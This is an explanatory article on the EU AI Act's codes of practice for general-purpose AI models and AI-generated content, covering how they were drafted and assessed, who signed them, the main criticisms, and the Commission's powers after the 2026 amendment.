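# Correcting the EU's AI codes of practice: the Commission's powers, and the remedies open to others

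## What the codes of practice are and who is responsible for them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and Council (2024) adopted it as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. Many of its duties are broad. For example, the company behind a very powerful model must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but the Act does not specify which tests the company should run or how often. Codes of practice are voluntary documents that supply this kind of detail, and companies may follow them to show that they meet certain duties in the Act. The EU has two. The GPAI code, for providers of general-purpose AI models, came out on 10 July 2025, and the content-labelling code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, came out on 10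 June 2026.

The rules on codes changed soon afterwards, when the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to a note by the law firm COBALT, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Both codes predate the amendments, so the 2024 version of the Act governed how they came about, while the amended version governs what the Commission may do with them now.

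### The duties behind the codes

A general-purpose AI model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can competently perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Its provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. Under Article 53, the provider must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities and give useful information to companies that build the model into their own products. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders who have opted out of data mining, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is classified as having systemic risk.

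Systemic risks, as the Act uses the term, are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, such as dangers to public health, security or fundamental rights. A model is presumed to be in this class once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Article 55 also requires its provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025.

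Article 50 addresses a different risk, that people will mistake AI-generated content for the real thing. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form so that software can detect it. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must disclose deep fakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking.

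The Commission's original proposal of 2021 contained only one of the duties that the codes cover, the disclosure of deep fakes. The two legislators reacted differently to ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though neither proposed codes of practice. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, wanted to extend the rules for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems once the Commission had adopted an implementing act (a binding measure that sets out how to apply a law). Parliament wanted specific duties for what it called foundation models.

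The idea of using codes seems to have come from France, Germany and Italy. In an informal paper of November 2023, the three governments opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Codes then entered the draft AI Act during the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, which ended in a political agreement on 8 December 2023. Several of the provisions on codes are unclear, and because those negotiations have no public record, readers cannot look up what the legislators meant.

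The codes were a stopgap for general-purpose models. Companies may rely on them "until a harmonised standard is published", and European standards take years to write. The Commission had not yet requested such a standard when the GPAI code came out.

### The AI Office is the Commission

The AI Office, to which the Act gives many tasks, is part of the Commission, not a separate regulator. Article 3(47) of the 2024 Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places it inside the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), the Commission's digital department. The Office works under that department's annual management plan and the Commission's internal procedures,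 and its officials come from the department's staff. A footnote in the Decision adds that, despite its name, the Office is not a "European Office" in the sense of the EU's Financial Regulation.

Member states raised the matter again in late 2025, when the Commission proposed giving the Office more supervisory work, asking whether it would be independent enough and whether it would become an agency. The Commission answered, in the slides that make up the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that the Office remains part of the Commission and that the new powers do not require an agency. The Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority (a national body that checks whether products obey the law) without being one, so in the Commission's view the independence requirements for those authorities do not apply to it.

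So when "the Commission corrects the AI Office", one institution corrects itself, with no higher regulator reviewing a lower one. The wording of the amended Act can make them look like separate institutions, because the legislators replaced "AI Office" with "Commission" in some provisions on codes, such as Article 50(7), but left it in others, such as Article 56(8) on reviewing a code.

It matters who acts within the Commission. The staff of the AI Office organise the drafting of codes, deal with companies and prepare decisions. They work under a politician, the Commissioner in charge of the digital portfolio. In July 2025 this was Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reported that she urged companies to sign the GPAI code. The College of Commissioners,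 with one member from each of the 27 member states, takes the Commission's formal decisions collectively, though it can delegate routine ones. An official's email about what a code means therefore has much less authority than a decision of the College, even though both come from "the Commission".

The AI Board is not part of the Commission. Under Article 65, it has one representative per member state, and one of them chairs it. The AI Office attends without a vote, but it provides the Board's secretariat and prepares its agenda, so the Board depends on the Commission for much of its daily work. The Board mainly advises. Under the 2024 version of the Act, the Board and the AI Office both had to assess whether a code was adequate. Since 27 July 2026, the Commission has been responsible for that assessment, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

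### How the GPAI code came about

The AI Office invited people to take part on 30 July 2024, just before the Act entered into force, and opened a public consultation that drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting at the end of September. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, cites a higher Commission figure of nearly 1,400 participants in the first round of drafting. To take part, companies had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to. Civil society groups needed a presence in the EU and a legitimate interest, and academics needed relevant expertise.

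Thirteen independent experts, not these participants, wrote the code. They were the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The AI Office selected them but did not pay them. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and a majority worked at institutions outside the EU. They also collected comments and moderated discussions. Unlike the committees that write European standards, they did not need consensus, and on some points they adopted rules that many participants had rejected.

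They published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, with a round of comments after each. The second draft grew to 66 pages from the first draft's 36, and the third split the material into separate documents. The Act had required a finished code by 2 May 2025. The final version came out more than two months late, on 10 July, in three separately authored chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

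Providers of general-purpose models had better access to the chairs than other participants did. The AI Office invited providers to dedicated workshops with the chairs, while the others mostly met the chairs in four plenary sessions, where few could speak. The chairs were free to hold further meetings with anyone who asked. The unequal treatment drew criticism, but it has some basis in Article 56(3), under which the AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of codes, while civil society, academia and others "may support the process". Providers are also the only ones who have to carry out the duties.

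As well as organising the meetings, the AI Office framed the consultation questions, gave the chairs legal advice and worked with them throughout to keep the text consistent. It also wrote the template for the public summary of training content in-house, although Article 56(2) says the codes should cover the level of detail in that summary. Participants could comment once, on the Office's preliminary ideas. The template binds every provider, whether or not the provider has signed the code. Someone who objects to the template is objecting to the Office's own document, which is separate from the code.

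Member states played a small part, mostly because the AI Board had only just started work and the national authorities did not yet exist. Parliament has no formal role under Article 56, but the AI Office consulted Parliament's working group on the AI Act in every round. The discussions between the chairs, the Office and the companies will stay largely private for some time, because the chairs signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing.

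On 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply, the AI Office and the AI Board published their assessments that the code was adequate. Companies had already begun to sign it.

### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported 26 first signatories, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The list has since become shorter. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, its official page on the code, named 21 companies:

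- **Large US companies and model developers:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow.
- **Others:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

The difference does not prove that companies have withdrawn. They may do so at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), but the Commission lists only signatories that agree to be named, and new signatures can take a while to appear.

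xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has signed only the safety and security chapter. It must show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. The Act does not clearly provide for this choice. Article 56(7) expressly allows the reverse, under which a provider without systemic-risk models limits itself to the duties in Article 53. In practice the Commission treats the three chapters as documents that companies can sign separately, which means that a dispute over one chapter need not touch the other two. Meta refused to sign at all, as Marcelin and Apraxine note.

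The signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently.

### The content-labelling code

The AI Office used much the same method for its second code, with participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the code was published on 10 June 2026 and received positive assessments from the Commission on 8 July and the AI Board on 9 July. Both bodies assessed it because the 2024 procedure still applied.

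The code has one section for providers, on machine-readable marking and detection, and another for deployers, on labelling deep fakes and certain texts. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a company may sign either section or both, but may not choose individual commitments. Developers of generative models and makers of watermarking tools may sign the provider section too, even where Article 50(2) does not bind them directly. The Commission asked those who wanted to be on the first public list to submit their forms by 27 July 2026, and it accepts signatures after that date. It began collecting signatures before it had assessed the code, so the early ones were conditional on a positive assessment.

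### What following a code gives a company

Following a code gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, as Articles 53(4) and 55(2) expressly provide for general-purpose models. It is good evidence of compliance, but it does not create a presumption of conformity. The same paragraphs give that stronger effect to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the reference of such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities must presume that a company that complies with the standard meets the duties it covers, unless they can show otherwise.

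Under the 2024 version there was some doubt about when even this weaker effect began. Article 53(4) refers to an "approved" code, and it was unclear whether a positive assessment was enough or whether the Commission also had to approve the code by implementing act. The European Parliament and Council settled the point in recital 41 of the 2026 amendment, part of the explanatory preamble. Codes have "limited legal effect", and providers should be able to rely on one that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2). The second reference must be a slip for 55(2), since Article 54 concerns companies' representatives in the EU.)

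The practical advantages of signing are probably worth more to companies than the legal one. In its FAQ on the GPAI code, the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code. It also said it would assume good faith if a signatory did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing. A company that does not sign must report its own measures and explain why they suffice, for instance by comparing them with the code in a gap analysis. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that do not sign it, and a mistake in it can affect them too.

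A code cannot change the duties in the Act. If a chapter sets a lower standard than Article 55, a company that follows it fully may still be in breach of the Act. But the Commission, which has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, would have to bring the case, and it has already found the code adequate.

Responsibility for the content-labelling code is more spread out. Article 50 contains no sentence like the one in Article 53(4), so a company's right to rely on this code rests on the positive assessments. Reed Smith note that adherence is not conclusive proof of compliance, that authorities can still investigate, and that they may count adherence in a company's favour when setting a fine. These authorities are often national, but since 27 July 2026 the AI Office alone has supervised most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as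 those built into very large online platforms and search engines. So for many of the best-known chatbots and image generators, the Commission both assesses the code and checks whether the company has done what Article 50 requires.

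## What people have objected to, and who can be held to answer

Critics of the GPAI code have made five different complaints, and no single remedy covers them all. Some say the code's commitments fall short of the Act's requirements, while others say they go beyond them. Civil society groups objected to how the AI Office ran the drafting and to the commercial ties of the consultancies it hired. Rightsholders reject the copyright chapter as a bad bargain, an objection that could hold even if the chapter is lawful. A complainant who doesn't separate these complaints makes it easy for the Commission to answer only the weakest one.

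Much of the detailed criticism concerns the third draft, from March 2025, and the chairs rewrote several of the disputed passages before the final version came out in July.

### The code asks less than the Act

The main example is the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights. The draft had two lists of systemic risks. Providers had to assess those on the first, such as loss of control over a model. The second, in an appendix of risks for "potential consideration", included risks to fundamental rights and the risk that a model will generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images.

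Sixteen organisations and experts protested to Commissioner Virkkunen in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter published by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). They argued that providers would be able to choose which of these risks to assess, that external evaluators would then examine only the chosen ones, and that companies building on the model would have a weaker claim to information about the rest.

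The signatories also answered the arguments for the draft. The chairs had explained that they wanted to make compliance easy by using safety frameworks many companies already had. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to deal properly with human rights and child abuse material. Another argument was that risks to rights arise mainly in finished products, so the companies that build those products should handle them. The signatories replied that the Act requires model providers to handle these risks, whatever duties others have.

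The hardest legal question is what "systemic risk" means. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which seems to favour a narrow list of risks. But the same sentence mentions negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

Eight people who had negotiated the Act, including Parliament's rapporteur Brando Benifei, sided with the critics in their own letter that March. They wrote that a model's capabilities help determine whether the rules on systemic risk apply to it, but that once the rules apply, the provider must assess all the systemic risks the model may pose, including those to fundamental rights. Since the final negotiations left no public record, the letter is useful evidence of what the negotiators meant, but it is not law, and a court would start from the Act's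 wording.

The chairs removed the two lists from the final version. Torchio and Goodger (2025) welcomed this in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. Signatories must now systematically analyse whether other risks, such as child abuse material or harm to mental health, are systemic. Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the result as a "compromise", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. So pressure during drafting largely settled the biggest dispute of this kind before anyone needed a formal remedy.

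Some criticisms still apply to the final text. Torchio and Goodger object that its list of risks leaves out discrimination, that the chairs dropped whistleblower protection, and that regulators receive full reports on a model only when the company releases it. These may be good reasons to improve the code, but an omission makes it inadequate only if the Act requires what is missing. A complaint about energy consumption by a member of the European Parliament comes closer to meeting that test, because the code seems to exempt providers from part of a specific duty in the Act. The Commission replied that it could judge the code only as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

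### The code asks more than the Act

On 18 July 2025, Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign the code because it created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). The text may not have been the whole reason, since Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, note that Meta had announced in February, months before the final version, that it would not sign. According to another account, however, Meta's top lobbyist left open the possibility of signing if the code changed significantly.

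Kaplan's objection is hard to judge in such general terms. The legal scholar Martin Ebers made a more precise case against the third draft in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), with three examples:

- **External evaluation:** Providers of models with systemic risk had to obtain an outside assessment before release. Ebers reads the Act as requiring adversarial testing, but not by outsiders.
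- **Other people's data:** Providers had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether a crawler had respected robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers what they may collect.
- **Infringing output:** Providers had to take reasonable steps to prevent products built on their models from repeatedly generating content that infringes copyright.

Ebers objected that a code may explain the Act's duties but may not add to them, since only the legislators can do that. Ebers did not say that these measures were unreasonable.

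The example of external evaluation is still relevant, because the final code kept the requirement, with an exception for models "similarly safe" to ones that already comply. But the example is weaker than Ebers suggests, because Recital 114 of the Act already mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. The code narrows a choice that the Act left more open, and whether that adds a duty or explains one is a matter of degree.

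The European Commission responds to all such objections in its questions and answers on the code, last updated in July 2026. It maintains that because the code is voluntary, it imposes no obligations and stays within the Act's scope. This is legally sound, and Meta's refusal shows that a company can decline. It is less convincing in practice, because the code is also the benchmark for companies that do not sign, so an excessive commitment can make compliance more expensive for them too.

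*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis from early 2025, argues that codes can translate legal duties into practical steps, but can also record good practice and let companies promise more than the law requires. The Commission should then keep these extra promises separate from the legal minimum when it enforces the Act, or companies will have no reason to make them. The Commission has not clearly made this distinction. Its promise to focus on whether signatories keep to the code treats all the commitments alike.

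The complaints that the code requires too little and that it requires too much could both be right, because the same chapter could go beyond the Act on external evaluation and fall short of it on fundamental rights. A complainant therefore needs to identify the passage.

### The drafting was unfair or opaque

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, investigated the drafting with the German group LobbyControl. Its *Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025, presents their findings, based on interviews with insiders and on companies' lobbying papers. Fifteen US companies, nearly half of those on the reported list, were invited to the workshops for model providers. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to the groups' sources, never received the minutes they had been promised.

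In the larger meetings, these organisations submitted questions beforehand through an online tool, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could react only with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen to look for possible allies. Deadlines for requesting a speaking slot sometimes passed before the document under discussion had arrived.

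Providers also complained. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did heavily outnumber developers, but that is weak evidence of how much access each organisation had.

Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. This suggests, but does not prove, that their lobbying caused the change. The chairs had already introduced a list of optional risks in the second draft, and in the final draft they stopped separating optional risks from the others.

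The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of the third draft, in which it offered providers dedicated workshops and said that the chairs also planned to invite civil society and downstream companies to additional ones. A civil society workshop followed, but one participant said that by then the organisers would consider only minor changes.

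A co-chair of the copyright working group has since given a better defence, which admits that providers got special treatment and justifies it. The co-chair cites Article 56(3), which gives providers a larger part in the drafting than others, and points out that only providers can sign the code and that they know best how their technology works and what its limits are.

This is a reasonable defence of separate workshops, but it does not explain why others could not see the minutes or a list of participants. Nor does it address the more serious allegation by Nemitz and Oueslati, who wrote in June 2025 that a few leading US companies had received exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Experts in the working groups also told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission had become markedly less transparent around the time of the third draft. The brief still concludes that the Commission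 mostly managed the process skilfully.

Someone who felt excluded from the drafting of a code would struggle to name a specific rule that the AI Office broke. Regulation 1025/2012 requires European standards bodies to publish their work programmes and to encourage consumer groups and small companies to take part, but no comparable EU law governs the drafting of codes. Ebers goes too far in concluding that the process had no structured rules, transparency or democratic safeguards, because the Office published every draft and consulted Parliament's working group in each round, and the AI Board assessed the result. But the Office largely decided for itself how to do these things.

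Standard-setting rules would not have prevented every complaint. Corporate Europe Observatory has also complained to the Ombudsman about the transparency of AI standards, as the European Commission's reply in that case shows. Still, rules would give complainants something to measure the Commission's conduct against, and Torchio and Goodger recommend that the Commission adopt official guidelines before organising more codes.

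### Those who helped with the drafting had conflicting interests

The AI Office hired a consortium to support the work on the code, under a framework contract from 2022. Its members were the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to companies that the code would affect:

- **Wavestone** announced in 2023 that Microsoft had chosen it to help introduce the Copilot AI assistant in French companies. It received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already working for the AI Office.
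- **Intellera** had belonged since April 2024 to Accenture, which described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia.
- **CEPS** counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they allege that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules on general-purpose AI. The Commission's tender had excluded companies with conflicting interests that "may negatively affect the contract performance". The complainants argue that a consultancy with such an interest should not have received the contract. They could also cite a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman warned against giving policy contracts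 to companies with a stake in the market concerned.

Under the EU's Financial Regulation, a business tie is a conflict of interest only if it could affect the contractor's capacity to work independently, impartially and objectively. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the two groups consulted, said that the Commission has wide discretion and that ties do not automatically amount to a conflict. Demmke thought the arrangement "not illegal" but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view, and said it would be important to know whether the consortium had declared its ties and whether the Commission had checked them.

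Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors handled communications, prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The last task is the most sensitive because the chairs received more than 1,600 written submissions, and a slanted summary could have influenced them. Nobody has published evidence of a slanted summary. But a complainant does not have to show that the contractors changed the code, since the rule concerns the risk to their impartiality.

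The Commission had not replied to the two groups' questions when their April report appeared. Wavestone refused to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and its two partners did not respond.

### The code is lawful, but a group rejects it

On 30 July 2025, 40 organisations of authors, performers, publishers, producers and other rightsholders rejected the code, the Commission's guidelines and its template for summaries of training content. In their *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), hosted by IFPI, the recording industry's international federation, they wrote that the drafters had "largely ignored" the people Article 53 was meant to protect. They asked the Commission to revisit the whole package and asked Parliament and the member states to challenge the process.

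The coalition accuses the Commission of betraying the Act's objectives, so it would not describe itself as complaining about a lawful text. But its statement does not compare any particular measure with the duty in Article 53 to have a copyright policy. Without that comparison, the complaint is a political objection to the balance the drafters struck. The Act requires the drafters to help providers comply with the law, and does not give rightsholders a veto.

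More specific criticisms could support a legal complaint. Torchio and Goodger point out that the final measures on access to works and on opt-outs cover only material that companies gather by web crawling, although developers also obtain data in other ways. If the duty in Article 53 extends to those other sources, the copyright chapter may not cover all of it. The third draft's change from firm duties to "reasonable efforts" is harder to challenge, because the Act does not say how far a company must go.

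The European Commission (2025) gave its fullest reply on copyright to the French Senate, which had sent it a critical opinion. In a letter of 18 August, Commissioner Wopke Hoekstra described the code as a compromise written by independent experts, and said the Commission had passed them the Senate's opinion before they finished. The Commission and the AI Board had then found the code adequate, and all member states could give their views through the Board. Hoekstra added that the code helps companies comply only with the AI Act. It does not show that they comply with copyright law, and rightsholders can still sue over infringements.

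A weak copyright chapter in the code takes away no one's rights, but rightsholders need to know whether a company used their work before they can sue effectively. Nina George of the European Writers' Council told Corporate Europe Observatory that without a list of the titles used, authors can't file complaints or check whether companies respect their opt-outs. For many rightsholders, the Commission's template for training summaries may therefore be a better target than the code.

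### Who answers for the code

The copyright co-chair who defended the provider workshops nevertheless concludes that accountability remains unclear. The chairs wrote the text, companies signed it, and the Commission and the AI Board approved it, but no actor controlled all three steps and there was no formal vote. The signatures and approvals came within about three weeks of publication, which suggests to the co-chair that the text already respected the limits set by all the main actors.

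The Commission tends to emphasise the experts' role. In its press release of 10 July 2025, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, it announced that it had "received" a tool developed by 13 independent experts. Hoekstra's letter and the reply about energy consumption also present the code as something other people wrote and the Commission only judged.

The chairs, the signatories and the members of the AI Board are poorly placed to answer for the code. The chairs hold no public office, and their confidentiality declaration limits what they may disclose. Signatories answer for their own compliance with the Act, but not for the code's wording. The members of the AI Board can explain their assessment to their own governments, but they had little part in the drafting.

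There is a strong case that the Commission answers for the whole. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati argued shortly before publication that it had a duty to make the code honour the Act, and that it could adopt a more rigorous version without the companies' signatures. (Since 27 July 2026 the Commission can no longer give a code general validity, but it may still adopt common rules where a code is missing or inadequate.)

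Ebers reaches a similar conclusion from case law. The Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law even though private bodies write them, and Ebers expects it to treat codes in the same way. If so, the Commission cannot simply accept the drafters' text. The comparison is imperfect, because a harmonised standard has a stronger legal effect than a code, but the copyright co-chair also thinks that the positive assessments made the code part of EU law.

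The second view is more convincing for most purposes. Several people shaped the text, but the AI Office chose the drafters, organised their work and gave them legal advice. The Commission then declared the result adequate and promised to base its enforcement on it. These were all acts of the Commission, and a complainant can ask it to justify them without finding out who wrote which sentence. The argument is stronger for future assessments, because under the 2026 amendment the Commission makes them alone after hearing the Board.

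Responsibility is hardest to assign where the Act left the drafters a choice. If either of two copyright measures would have been adequate, the Commission can fairly say that the experts chose between them, and it has no legal duty to prefer the one they rejected. Rightsholders who wanted the rejected measure have to persuade politicians or the drafters of the code's next version.

### Which routes fit which complaint

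The routes in this table are possibilities, and several have strict conditions.

| Complaint | What the complainant needs to show | Routes that could address it |
|---|---|---|
| The code asks less than the Act | A duty in the Act that the code omits or weakens | A new assessment or review by the Commission; common rules; guidelines; enforcement of the Act against a company; the Ombudsman, if the Commission gives poor reasons; possibly the EU courts |
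| The code asks more than the Act | A commitment with no basis in the Act | Not signing, or signing only some chapters; a review of the code; guidelines; a court challenge if the Commission enforces the commitment against the company |
| The drafting was unfair or opaque | Unequal treatment or secrecy that the Commission cannot justify | The Ombudsman; requests for documents; questions from Parliament; clearer rules for the next code |
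| Those who helped with the drafting had conflicting interests | An interest that could affect their impartiality, or the Commission's failure to check for one | The Ombudsman; requests for the contract documents; Parliament's scrutiny of spending; the EU's auditors |
| The code is lawful, but a group rejects it | Enough political support for a different balance | The next review of the code; Parliament and the member states; an amendment to the Act; for rightsholders, copyright claims in court |

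## How the Commission assesses a code, and whether it can change one

Critics who want a code corrected will eventually have to deal with the Commission, because it decides whether a code is adequate. The Commission says it can judge a code only as a whole and cannot amend parts of it. It is right that it cannot rewrite a code, but its claim that it cannot judge the parts separately is much weaker and fits badly with how it has assessed and applied the GPAI code.

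### Article 56(6) before and after 27 July 2026

Article 56(6) contains the rules on assessing a code for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council replaced the whole paragraph in the 2026 amendment.

| Question | 2024 version | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55? | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
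| Who must publish an assessment? | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission |
| Who monitors whether a code achieves its objectives? | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission and the Board |
| May the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity? | Yes | No |

The change from "AI Office" to "Commission" has little effect, because the Act treats the two as the same body. But the Board has lost something close to a veto. In guidelines of 18 July 2025, the Commission wrote that providers could rely on a code that both the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate. On that view, providers could not have used the GPAI code to demonstrate compliance if the Board had refused. The Commission may now override the Board. The Act does not define "utmost account", but in EU law the phrase usually means that an authority must seriously consider an opinion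 and give reasons for departing from it.

The Board also no longer has to publish anything. If it criticises a future code, outsiders may find out only from the Commission's reasons or by asking for the document.

The Board may gain influence in one respect, because it now has to give its opinion before the Commission does. In its opinion on the GPAI code, the Commission noted that the Board would issue a separate assessment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined general-purpose artificial intelligence code of practice*. On the content-labelling code, the Board followed the Commission by a day. From now on, the Commission can take account of the Board's opinion only if it already has it. Someone who objects to a new code therefore has reason to approach the national representatives on the Board before the Commission decides.

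The amended Article 50(7) sends codes on AI-generated content through the same procedure, but the wording of the test is stricter. The Commission must ask whether following such a code is "adequate to ensure compliance" with the duties, whereas it asks only whether a code on general-purpose models "covers" them. A vague commitment could meet the looser test but fail the stricter one. The Commission has not yet had to apply the stricter wording, because it assessed the content-labelling code under the 2024 version.

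### The end of general validity

The deleted part of Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union". A committee of member-state representatives would first have voted on the draft act.

The Act never explained what general validity meant. In its FAQ on the GPAI code, the Commission said it would make following the code a means of demonstrating compliance. The co-chair of the copyright working group, who has written about the legal status of the codes, thought it would have made the code the only means, for signatories and non-signatories alike. For that reason, the co-chair thought the Commission should give general validity only to a code that had demonstrably worked and had no adequate rival.

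There is no sign that the Commission used the power for either code. Companies that consider the GPAI code excessive, as Meta does, can welcome the power's removal, since the Commission can no longer use it to extend the code to everyone. Critics who find a code too weak have lost a stage at which governments could have refused to endorse it.

The official explanations for the change are thin. In its proposal of 19 November 2025, the Commission called the amendments "technical in nature". It prepared no impact assessment because it saw no policy options worth testing and comparing. The general recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) present the amendments as a response to "certain implementation challenges", such as late standards and slow national preparations. Neither problem has much to do with codes. Recital 41 comes closer to a reason by describing codes as having "limited legal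 effect". If following a code proves so little, a formal vote by the member states may seem excessive.

France asked to keep approval by implementing act. In early 2026, before the European Parliament and Council had settled the text, 21 governments sent written comments on a draft by the Council presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's meetings. Only France and Estonia commented on the provisions about codes of practice. France entered a "strong reservation", arguing that codes would have far-reaching consequences, that the Board could not offer the same legal certainty and oversight as a committee vote, and that only implementing acts guaranteed the member states "effective control".

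The French objection is partly right, because a committee vote can stop the Commission and a Board opinion cannot. But the old procedure gave governments less control than France implied. The Commission could choose whether to use it, and in 2025 it told companies they could rely on the GPAI code without it. To give governments the control France wanted, the legislators would have had to make approval compulsory.

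Estonia asked who draws up the codes if the Commission does not, and suggested adding the words "by the stakeholders". The legislators did not add them, so the Act does not say who draws up the codes.

They did strengthen the draft in other ways. The draft provided that the Commission and the Board "may" assess a code on AI-generated content, and only against the duty to mark such content. Under the final Article 50(7), the Commission "shall" assess it, and must also consider the duty to label deep fakes and certain texts. The Commission therefore cannot decline to assess a future labelling code because the judgement is difficult.

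### What the Commission examined in 2025 and 2026

The Commission published its opinion on the GPAI code on 1 August 2025, 22 days after the final text came out. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025), the Commission concluded that the code "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, has clear objectives and fits the Act. It also pointed to the code's practical tools, including a form for documenting a model and appendices on types of risk and ways of reducing them.

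The Commission detailed which duties the code covered. According to Digital Policy Alert, these included the documentation that Annex XI of the Act requires, the reporting of serious incidents under Article 55(1)(c) and the protection of models against attack under Article 55(1)(d).

This kind of check shows that each duty has a counterpart in the code, but most critics dispute whether the counterpart is strong enough. Neither CADE nor Digital Policy Alert mentions any reply to objections raised during the drafting, for example about fundamental rights or external evaluation. The copyright co-chair says the Commission and the Board rubber-stamped the text. If so, the real scrutiny took place during the drafting, and the published assessment is a poor record of it.

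The Commission did note one weakness, that the final GPAI code has no formal key performance indicators to measure whether its commitments achieve their purpose. Article 56(4) requires the AI Office and the Board to aim for codes that include such indicators "as appropriate", and the second draft did include them. CADE report that the Commission considered the code's reporting commitments, especially those on systemic risk, adequate for current implementation.

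This decision was defensible, since "as appropriate" leaves room for judgement, but it makes later monitoring harder. The Commission and the Board must regularly evaluate whether companies are achieving the code's objectives, but they have no agreed indicators for doing so. They depend largely on what companies report and what they can find out themselves.

In July 2026, four weeks after the content-labelling code came out, the Commission and the Board found it adequate for the duties to mark and label content in Article 50(2) and (4), and for the rules in Article 50(5) on how and when people must receive the information. According to a notice from the European Outdoor Group, a trade association, titled *EC unveils final Code of Practice on AI-generated content*, the Board counted eight commitments for providers and deployers.

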